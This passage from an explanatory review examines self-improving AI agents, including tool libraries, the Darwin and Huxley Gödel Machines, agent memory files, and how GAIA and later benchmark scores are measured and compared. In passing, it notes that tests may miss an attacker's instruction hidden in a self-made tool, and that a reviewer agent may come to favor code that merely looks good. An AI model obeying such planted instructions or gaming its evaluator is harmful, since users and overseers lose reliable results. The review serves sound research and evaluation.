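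The loss falls whenever the ratio for the latest questions (here 5/500 = 0.01) is lower than the ratio for all the earlier ones (0.05). Li and colleagues prove this. They also prove that the loss approaches zero in proportion to 1/t if the agent eventually stops creating tools but keeps calling them at a steady rate. The second proof assumes that the library stops growing, so it can't be used to show that growth will stop.

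Neither number in the formula measures whether the tools work. If the agent calls the footnote-dropping script 500 times, the loss falls as much as it would with a correct script. Some faults even lower the loss. If a page-reading tool often fails and the agent makes 300 extra calls to try again, the loss drops to 25/1,200, or about 0.021.

Li and colleagues got better evidence by freezing the library at different points and testing each version on 200 questions. Accuracy rose sharply between the version saved 10% of the way through HLE and the one saved at 40%, then improved little. This suggests that the early tools helped, but it doesn't identify which of the 97 tools give wrong results.

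### Testing tools before storing them

*Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests new tools for faults before adding them to the library. After each task, a language model critiques the agent's work without access to the correct answer. The system then writes tests based on the critique and runs the new tool on them. If the tool fails, the model revises it and writes new tests. The system stores the tool only once it passes them all.

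On GAIA, 32.7% of the first drafts passed, rising to 51.0% when the agent could consult notes from earlier attempts at making tools, including which errors had come up and how it had fixed them. Even with the notes, a system that stored every first draft would have kept many tools with detectable faults. The tests may also miss some faults. A model that overlooked footnotes when it wrote the script may overlook them again when it writes the test, and an instruction an attacker has hidden in a tool could also go undetected.

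The agent's memory also helped it with other kinds of tasks. When Cheng and colleagues gave it the memory it had built up on GAIA, it did better on all seven of their other benchmarks than with an empty memory. But the memory contained advice and descriptions of specialist agents as well as tools, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* requires more for self-improvement than saving tools. An agent must keep its changes and reuse them, and a comparison with the earlier agent must show that they help. Few tool libraries include such a comparison for each tool. Some coding agents routinely make this comparison because they treat every change as a new version of the whole agent and benchmark that version.

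The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, a theoretical proposal from 2003 for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for an agent based on a language model, so they replace the proof with an experiment. Even a tool for running tests, for example, may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different project.

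The recent systems share a basic loop:

1. The system chooses a version of the agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original.
2. That version looks at past test results and edits its own code, including its tools and prompts. The language model's parameters stay the same.
3. The system tests the new version on a set of benchmark tasks.
4. If the new version still works, the system adds it to the archive with its score, and the loop starts again.

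The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also places Live-SWE-agent in this line of research, although that agent doesn't build an archive of tested versions.

#### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always let the best version so far write the next one. They defined "best" by a formula that also takes cost and speed into account:

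U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/$10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300 s))

Here p is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost per problem in dollars and t is the time per problem in seconds. If the agent runs out of time, U is halved. At $2 per problem, an agent that scores 0.5 and takes 120 seconds per problem gets a U of 0.60, the same as one that scores 0.6 and takes 180 seconds. The extra minute per problem cancels out a gain of ten percentage points in the benchmark score.

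The original agent could change a file only by overwriting it, so it soon wrote itself tools for editing part of a file. In iteration 9, it added a tool for finding where a program defines a name. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 15 iterations cost about $7,000. The agent's score rose from 17% to a high of 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked to make sure they can be solved.

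The last four versions scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%, so either a single change could undo much of the progress or the measurements were noisy. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Robeyns and colleagues also used the same 50 tasks throughout, and the highest of 16 scores probably includes some luck. The rise from 17% to about 50% is too large to be only noise, but the agent might do worse on new tasks. It hardly improved in a separate run on mathematics and science questions, because the underlying model already did well without the extra code.

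#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Always building on the best version can lead to a dead end, since a change that lowers the score now may make a better change possible later. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore gives every version in its archive some chance of being chosen, though it favors those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen version reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code.

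Each new version first attempts 10 test tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of those and ranks in the top two then attempts another 140. Only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code, so testing in stages avoids spending much on agents that have broken themselves.

After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The best version could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. It also made several attempts at each task and used a language model to choose among them. The improvement therefore came partly from the workflow, and the repeated attempts make each task more expensive.

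Zhang, Hu and colleagues changed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. Polyglot, the other benchmark here, contains coding exercises in several programming languages:

| How the system makes new versions | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any version in the archive can modify itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best version always modifies itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
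| The latest working version always modifies itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change makes all later changes harder. Letting improved versions do the rewriting also helped, which supports the idea that a better coding agent is better at improving itself.

The gains did not always carry over. The best agent for Polyglot scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. When the model was changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the self-written program raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the score on Polyglot only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the 1.2-point gain on Polyglot is weak evidence.

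One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. That comes to $275 for each new version, or more than $500 for each one that could still edit code.

#### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore judges each agent by the results of its whole family, or clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

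estimated potential = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two offspring pass seven and eight of 20. Agent B passes only nine, but its offspring pass 13 and 14. A scores higher on its own, 60% against 45%. But the system compares clades, which combine each agent's results with those of its offspring. A's clade passes 27/60 = 45% and B's passes 36/60 = 60%, so the system is more likely to build on B. The choice is partly random, so the system also tries agents with few results.

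The system also decides after each test whether to run another test or create a new agent. It can abandon an agent that keeps failing instead of giving it a fixed number of tests.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems under the same conditions. All of them started with an agent that solved 24 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, used GPT-5 to make changes and GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks, and had a budget of 800 tests:

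| System | Tasks solved by the final agent | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 30 of 60 | Stopped early after repeated errors |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 of 60 | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 of 60 | 517 |

A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The saving in computation is more convincing, though some of it comes from running tests and changes in parallel. The clade score predicted the success of descendants better than the other systems' measures. When agents with more tests were given more weight, its correlation with the descendants' best results on these tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. The gap was much smaller when all agents were weighted equally, at 0.51 to 0.41.

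A longer run used all 500 tasks and 8,000 tests, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks that were not used in the search, taken from another version of SWE-bench. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the original agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people. The new agent solved about 11 more tasks than the original, which suggests that its improvements carry over to tasks outside the search, but only one more than SWE-agent.

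### Successors in 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code the agent can edit. Some versions of the agent added a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed, so the agents themselves began to decide what to keep from one round of improvement to the next.

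This helped outside coding, where skill at the task may not make an agent better at rewriting itself. On a test of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71. The zero is misleading because the original agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

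Agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics could also produce better agents for grading mathematics, while the original agent made little or no progress. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues traced nearly all of this benefit to the part of the program that makes changes. They note that their experiments kept the tasks and language models fixed and did not show that such systems speed up their own improvement.

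*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluator change along with the agent. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a reviewer agent gives feedback on each Polyglot task before the system runs the full test. This could reduce the compute the search needs, but the reviewer may come to favor code that merely looks good, so the real tests are still necessary.

Scores are now much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a result of 78.3% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7%. The two systems used different models, so the difference doesn't show that the newer search method is better. Small test sets remain common because testing is expensive. For *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the researchers asked ChatGPT to pick 60 representative tasks from each of two larger benchmarks. With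 60 tasks, a score of 78% has a standard error of about five points.

### What OpenClaw and Hermes store

Open-source agents that people run on their own computers mostly keep text. In early 2026, OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can use through messaging apps, stored its memory in Markdown files, which are plain text with simple formatting. One file held lasting facts and preferences, and dated files held daily notes. OpenClaw also kept transcripts of past sessions and loaded skills from folders.

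Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, kept one short file of notes about its work and another about its user. It stored past conversations in a searchable database. When it worked out a procedure during a task, it could also save that procedure as a skill. *EvoSkill* reported that people still wrote most skills at the time.

Users of such an agent rarely have a benchmark to run before the agent saves a note or skill, so a mistake in a skill may go unnoticed until it causes a visible problem. But the notes and skills are ordinary files, so users can open them and correct or delete any errors.

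## What do the headline scores measure?

Alita is known mostly for its score on GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions that Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues released in November 2023. Models were then close to solving several tests of academic knowledge, so the researchers looked for tasks that people find simple but tedious. The people who checked the questions answered 92% correctly. GPT-4 answered 15% correctly, even though the researchers chose suitable plugins for it by hand.

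### What a GAIA question involves

One of the easier questions asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the stomach bacterium H. pylori, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The answer is 90. The person who wrote the question recorded these steps:

1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the NIH website.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
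4. Limit the results to clinical trials.
5. Open the matching trial.
6. Check that it ran from January to May 2018.
7. Switch to the table view.
8. Find "Actual Enrollment" and write down the number.

This took eight minutes and only needed a web browser. Almost all of the work is searching, and the only reasoning is in checking the dates and choosing the right number. Other questions need a different mixture:

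| Question | Searching | Reading files or images | Running code or calculating | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people enrolled in the trial? | Find the trial's record | None | None | Check the dates |
| What did a fast-food chain earn from food, excluding drinks? | None | Open a spreadsheet | Add up the food columns | Decide which items are drinks |
| Which member of an astronaut's NASA group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes was it? | Find the group and its members' flight times | Identify the astronaut in a photograph | Compare the times in minutes | Plan the steps and leave out anyone who never flew |

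Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels. The 146 questions at Level 1 usually need at most one tool and five steps. The 245 at Level 2 need several tools and about five to ten steps, and the 75 at Level 3 can need any number of tools and steps. These limits are loose, since the clinical trial question is at Level 1 but took eight steps. People took about 7 minutes per question on average at Level 1 and 18 at Level 3.

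Every GAIA answer is a number, a few words or a short list. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, allowing for small differences in format, and gives no partial credit. This makes grading simple and objective, but the score doesn't reflect how the agent found the answer. GPT-4 got some of the web questions right without a browser because it had memorized the facts. If an agent writes a PDF reader that drops footnotes, the agent loses a point only when the answer depends on a footnote. GAIA also never requires an agent to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, so a high score doesn't show that the agent can safely do any of these.

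Mialon and colleagues gave each of 623 draft questions to two new people to make sure it had only one correct answer. They kept 68% as written and corrected or removed the rest. The human score of 92% is based only on questions that passed this check, and would probably have been lower on the original drafts.

The researchers published the answers to 166 questions, the validation set, for developers to practice on. They kept the answers to the other 300, the test set, secret. The current version has 165 validation questions and 301 test questions, according to *SCOPE* (2025). Alita's developers used the validation set. Because its answers are public, an agent with web access might find them, a problem discussed in a later section.

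### Alita and the systems it was compared with

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, Alita scored 75.15%, or 124 of the 165 questions. Its developers also reported a version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and listed these rivals:

| System | Level 1 (53 questions) | Level 2 (86) | Level 3 (26) | All 165 | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alita, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | 77.4% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 75.15% | 124 |
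| Alita, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 81.1% | 75.6% | 46.2% | 72.73% | 120 |
| A-World | 86.8% | 69.8% | 34.6% | 69.70% | 115 |
| OWL | 84.9% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 69.09% | 114 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% | 67.36% | About 111 |
| AutoAgent | 71.7% | 53.5% | 26.9% | 55.15% | 91 |
| Open Deep Research | 67.9% | 53.5% | 34.6% | 55.15% | 91 |
| OctoTools | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 18.40% | About 30 |

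Alita's lead came from the harder questions. A-World and OWL did better at Level 1, but Alita with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17 of the 26 Level 3 questions, compared with A-World's nine. With Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alita solved five more questions at Level 3 and one more at Level 2, but two fewer at Level 1.

The scores for OpenAI Deep Research and OctoTools don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 165. Their developers may have averaged several runs or used a different set of questions. OpenAI's system also ran on a different model, o3, so this ranking can't show how much Alita's self-made tools contributed to its score.

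Researchers at Princeton University ran other agents on the same 165 questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 23 evaluations with 14 models and two harnesses, Open Deep Research and Princeton's HAL Generalist Agent. The best run used the Princeton harness with Claude Opus 4 and extra reasoning. It solved 107 questions (64.85%) and cost $666. The same harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extra reasoning solved 106 questions for $122.

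The harness made a large difference. On Princeton's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, OpenAI's o4-mini model with little reasoning solved 96 questions in one harness and 79 in the other. Each combination of model and harness ran only once, so some of this difference may be luck.

### How much could be luck?

An agent that can answer 75% of all questions like GAIA's won't get exactly 75% on every set of 165. The standard error measures how much its score is likely to vary from one set to another:

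SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Alita, p is 0.7515 and n is 165, so the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.6 points, in each direction, from 68.6% to 81.7%. This range includes the scores of both A-World and OWL.

Alita and A-World may still differ in ability. Both answered the same questions, so the best way to compare them is question by question. Alita solved nine more. If it solved everything A-World did and nine others, the difference is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good agents would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 250 comparisons. But if Alita solved 34 questions that A-World missed, and A-World solved 25 that Alita missed, the difference could easily be luck. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers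 need to publish the result for each question. Alita's lead of 33 questions over Open Deep Research is too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

At Level 3, with only 26 questions, the margin of error for Alita's 65.4% is about 18 points. The two other benchmarks in Alita's evaluation were also small. MathVista contains mathematical problems with images, and PathVQA contains questions about medical images. Because of limited resources, Alita's developers randomly chose 100 questions from each:

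| Benchmark | Alita, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | Margin of error for Alita | OctoTools | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74% | ±8.6 points | 68% | 65% |
| PathVQA | 52% | ±9.8 points | 47% | 42% |

Alita leads OctoTools by six questions on one and five on the other, which is weak evidence that it is better at either.

Publishing only the best of several runs is a common source of inflated scores, and the margin of error doesn't account for it either. The best score includes some good luck that a new run probably won't repeat. GAIA's developers averaged their runs in the paper where they could, but they show only the best run of their own systems on the leaderboard.

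### The best of three attempts

Alita's developers also reported a score of 87.27%, or 144 questions, for the same version with three attempts at each question. This measure is called pass@3. In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, as *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) defines it for GAIA. If an agent attempts a question n times and gets it right c times, the usual estimate is:

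pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. If an agent gets the clinical trial question right in one of three attempts, its pass@1 is 1/3, its pass@2 is 2/3 and its pass@3 is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all the questions.

Under pass@3, an agent succeeds if any of its three attempts is correct. If the correct answer is 90 and the agent answers 90, 96 and 112, the grading program finds the 90 and awards the point. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick it out this way. Pass@3 is more useful when the user can check each attempt, for example by running tests on code.

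An agent that doesn't have the correct answer can still choose the answer it gives most often. OpenAI did something like this with Deep Research, using 64 attempts at each question. According to Steel.dev's *GAIA*, a list of published scores, this raised its result from 67.36% to 72.57%, a gain of about five points. Alita gained 12 points from three attempts, but only because the grader had the correct answers. The comparison is rough because the two systems are different.

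### Success on every attempt

Someone who gives an agent the same kind of task every week needs it to succeed each time. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With three attempts:

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one of three succeeds | All three succeed |
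|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

These formulas apply to a single question. They would be wrong for Alita's average score, because some questions are much easier for it than others. If Alita always solved the same 75% of the questions and always failed the rest, both measures would be 75%.

Alita's published scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions it solved on every attempt. If each of the three runs solved 124 questions, there were 372 correct answers, spread over the 144 questions that Alita solved at least once. The number solved all three times could be as low as 84, with the other 60 solved twice, or as high as 114, with the other 30 solved once. So Alita probably solved between 51% and 69% of the questions on every attempt, compared with 87% at least once.

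Results vary partly because agents search the live web and build each step on the one before, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out. If a search returns a different page, every later step may change.

Princeton's GAIA reliability page, *Benchmark*, rates 15 agents from 0 to 1 on how consistent their outcomes are across repeated runs. An agent with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.84, while one with 62.8% scored only 0.60. However, an agent with 12.9% accuracy also scored 0.84, presumably because it kept failing the same questions. The share of questions solved on every attempt avoids this problem because consistent failure doesn't raise it.

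### GAIA is nearly solved

*Long Term Memory* (2024) reports that a system called Omne took first place on GAIA's test set in October 2024 with 40.53%. By April 2026, Steel.dev listed two systems at 92.36%. The official *GAIA Leaderboard* includes an entry from June 2026 at 93.36%, slightly above the human score of 92%. Its organizers no longer accept results on the validation set, which they call "no longer informative". Alita scored its 75.15% on that set, so the result isn't directly comparable with these scores, but it is clearly no longer near the top.

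The test now does little to distinguish the best agents. An agent that scores 93.36% has missed only about 20 of the 301 test questions, and the margin of error is almost three points. Some of those questions may no longer be answerable, since Mialon and colleagues expected some of the web pages to disappear. The June entry used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so newer models have little room to show improvement.

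A high score is also weak evidence about any one model, because most of the leading systems combine several. Alibaba Cloud's OPS-Agentic-Search, one of the two that scored 92.36%, uses models from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Newer tests for general agents

Gaia2, the direct successor to GAIA, tests agents in an environment that keeps changing while they work. The agent has to deal with deadlines, unclear instructions and tools that fail at random. On Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, the top score is 42.1%, from GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, which scored 79.6% on searching for information but 0% on tasks with time limits. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 5.2% on the timed tasks but only 26.2% on searching. These results date from September 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

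More recent scores are available for other tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give the latest scores for APEX-Agents and OSWorld 2.0, two tests from earlier sections. APEX-Agents covers professional office work, and OSWorld 2.0 has long tasks on a desktop computer. The software company Vellum gives OpenAI's result on Agents' Last Exam, another test of computer use. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares models on a business automation test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test that covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law.

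| Test | Leading score | Model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Mercor |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Vellum |
| Business automation | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | Franzen |
| GDPx | 12% | Best model tested | November 2026 | Kan and colleagues |

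The score on APEX-Agents is almost the same as Alita's on GAIA, but the APEX-Agents tasks are much longer. Mercor describes them as work that takes professionals several hours, while people averaged 18 minutes on the hardest GAIA questions. Mercor gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's two-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may be due to chance.

These tests may not stay difficult for long either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models now reach top scores within months on benchmarks that their designers expected to stay difficult for years. R&D World (2026) lists a June 2026 score of 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* classed that version as a legacy test and used Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead. Scores are also near the maximum on BrowseComp, which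 tests web research and so resembles much of GAIA. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on it as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

The harness still affects the results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 62.7% of it with the organizers' standard harness and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the second harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so the model could build on its earlier work. This 37-point gap is larger than most differences between rival models on these tests.

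Longer tasks also make it more expensive to measure reliability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task in its index of nine tests, which does not include GAIA. At that price, a 165-task test would cost about $4,400 to run once and $13,000 to run three times.

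## How much of the gain comes from the tools the agent made?

Alita scored 20 percentage points higher on GAIA than Open Deep Research, the agent its developers started from. Its self-made tools may be the reason, but a gain like this has four possible causes:

- A better model. A stronger language model may answer more questions correctly with the same tools.
- A better harness. Clearer instructions or a better way of condensing long conversations may help the model even if it makes no tools.
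- More computation. An agent that attempts each question five times and gives its most common answer will usually beat one that attempts it once.
- The self-made tools. A script that reads scanned contracts may let the agent answer questions that it would otherwise get wrong.

The causes can also combine. A stronger model may write better tools, and an agent that makes tools spends extra computation on writing and testing them. To measure what the tools contribute, researchers need to keep the model, the rest of the harness and the budget the same. Few published comparisons keep all three the same.

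### Alita with a weaker model

The ranking that Alita led compares agents running on different models. It lists Open Deep Research at 55.15% without naming its model, but the same framework scored 27.88% when Alita's developers ran it with GPT-4o. Most of this 27-point difference, which is larger than Alita's lead, probably comes from the model.

Alita depends on its model just as much. It scored 72.73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but 43.64% with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. Li and colleagues found the same with Yunjue Agent, which scored 70.6% on DeepSearchQA with GPT-5 and 42.5% with GPT-5-mini.

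Alita's developers also ran some comparisons in which the model stayed the same. The base framework here is Open Deep Research, and the borrowed tools are ones that Alita had made earlier with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o:

| System | Model | Score on GAIA | Correct, of 165 | Correct at Level 3, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base framework | GPT-4o | 27.88% | 46 | 3 |
| Base framework with borrowed tools | GPT-4o | 33.94% | 56 | 4 |
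| Base framework | GPT-4o-mini | 21.82% | 36 | 1 |
| Base framework with borrowed tools | GPT-4o-mini | 29.09% | 48 | 3 |
| Alita, making its own tools | GPT-4o-mini | 43.64% | 72 | 5 |

With GPT-4o-mini, Alita answered twice as many questions as the base framework. Both systems used the same model, so the model can't explain the difference, and a gain of 36 questions is too large to be luck. But their harnesses also differ. Alita considers what it lacks before it starts, searches GitHub for code and repairs failed installations, while the base framework has more predefined tools. Alita may also use more computation per question, because it has to write and debug its tools. A more informative comparison would be between Alita and an otherwise identical copy that can't make tools.

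### Lending Alita's tools to another agent

The experiment with borrowed tools comes closer to measuring the tools' contribution, because it changes the tools but not the model or the framework. With the borrowed tools, the base framework answered 12 more questions when it used GPT-4o-mini and 10 more when it used GPT-4o. Alita's developers conclude that the tools are useful in general, because scores rose at all three levels of difficulty.

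This conclusion is too strong, because Alita made the tools while answering the same GAIA questions that the developers then used to test the tools. For example, a tool written for the question about the astronaut who spent the least time in space might look up flight times for the right group of NASA astronauts and convert them to minutes. An agent given that tool would not have to work out how to approach the question, and a badly written tool could even contain the answer. The developers describe the tools as "fit to GAIA by trial and error". They could have tested whether the tools were useful more generally by making them on half of the questions and letting agents use them only on the other half.

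The stronger model that wrote the borrowed tools also accounts for part of their benefit, as when GPT-4o-mini calls a program written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Alita paper compares lending tools this way to distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs.

GPT-4o-mini answered 72 questions when it made its own tools in Alita but only 48 when it borrowed these tools, which is surprising because a stronger model had written them for the same questions. The agent may have had trouble choosing the right tool from the collection, or a tool may help most when the agent writes it for the problem at hand. The rest of Alita's harness and any extra computation could also account for the difference. We can't tell from the total scores which of these explanations is right.

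### How much can a harness do without new tools?

A change of harness can raise a score by about 30 points without giving the agent any new tools. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results from November 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists only the 100% score. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, not its hidden reasoning.

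More computation doesn't explain the difference either. ARC Prize published the costs for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

The adapted harness scored higher and cost less at every level, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same rules again. OpenAI's article *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings kept the model's reasoning and summarized long conversations instead of cutting off their beginnings.

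GPT-6 Astra did make tools when ARC Prize put it in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote "maze_solver.py" to find a path, "combat_solver.py" for the fighting rules and "patrol_solver.py" to predict where the guards would move. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The model didn't need these tools to get a high score, since it reached 99.9% in the adapted harness without them.

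The harness also matters on GAIA. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on the Level 1 and Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each question in each harness. One harness was a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, another wrote a plan before using any tools, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

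The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had a web browser, while the other harnesses had a search tool, so the predefined tools may account for part of the difference. Even so, the results show that a gain as large as Alita's 22 points, with the model unchanged, could come mostly from the harness.

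Harnesses seem to matter less in some recent tests of coding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models on 642 tasks with three harnesses. One harness had only a command line, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model explained 2.7%, and the task explained 32%. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. If about half of all attempts succeed, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.3% of it corresponds to a standard deviation in success rate of √(0.003 × 0.25), or about three percentage points, between harnesses. The same calculation gives about eight points between models.

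The extra tools sometimes reduced token use instead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one of the harnesses with file tools and 2.6 million with only a command line. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. An agent that writes its own search or editing tool might likewise use fewer tokens without becoming more accurate, and comparing scores alone would not show this.

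Other coding results show larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, an earlier version of the same benchmark: 45.9% with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. A new tool-making agent therefore has to beat a good ordinary harness, because a lead over a poor one is weak evidence that its tools help.

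### Live-SWE-agent and its reminder

Live-SWE-agent provides a better comparison than Alita because it differs from mini-SWE-agent mainly in its instructions for making tools and the reminder after each command. Xia and colleagues ran it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and compared it with existing results for mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Extra tasks solved | Average cost per task |
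|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 16 | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 17 | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 24 | $0.56 to $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 16 | $0.46 to $0.48 |

The gains are modest but consistent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent solved 24 more of the 500 tasks than the agent it was compared with. That difference is unlikely to be luck unless the two agents' results differed on more than about 150 tasks. Live-SWE-agent also cost 21% more with this model, so extra computation could explain some of the gain, but not the gain with GPT-5, where the average cost fell slightly.

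To see which of their additions helped, Xia and colleagues ran three versions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a random 50 of the tasks:

| Version | Tools made per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions for making tools | 0 | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Instructions in the opening prompt | 2.92 | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| The same instructions and a reminder after each command | 3.28 | 38 of 50 (76%) |

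The opening instructions led the agent to make almost three tools per task, but it solved only one more task. The reminder added about one tool for every three tasks, and the agent solved six more. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads to tools that suit the particular problem better. It also tells the agent to look back over its work, which could help it notice a mistake or abandon a bad approach even without making another tool. If so, part of the gain comes from the harness. A reminder to review the work that doesn't mention tools would test this.

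The full system's 14-point gain on the 50 tasks is also nearly three times its 4.8-point gain with the same model on all 500. The larger test is more reliable, so the smaller one probably overstates the benefit. GPT-5-Mini's results differed in the opposite direction, with a two-point loss on the 50 tasks and a 3.2-point gain on all 500.

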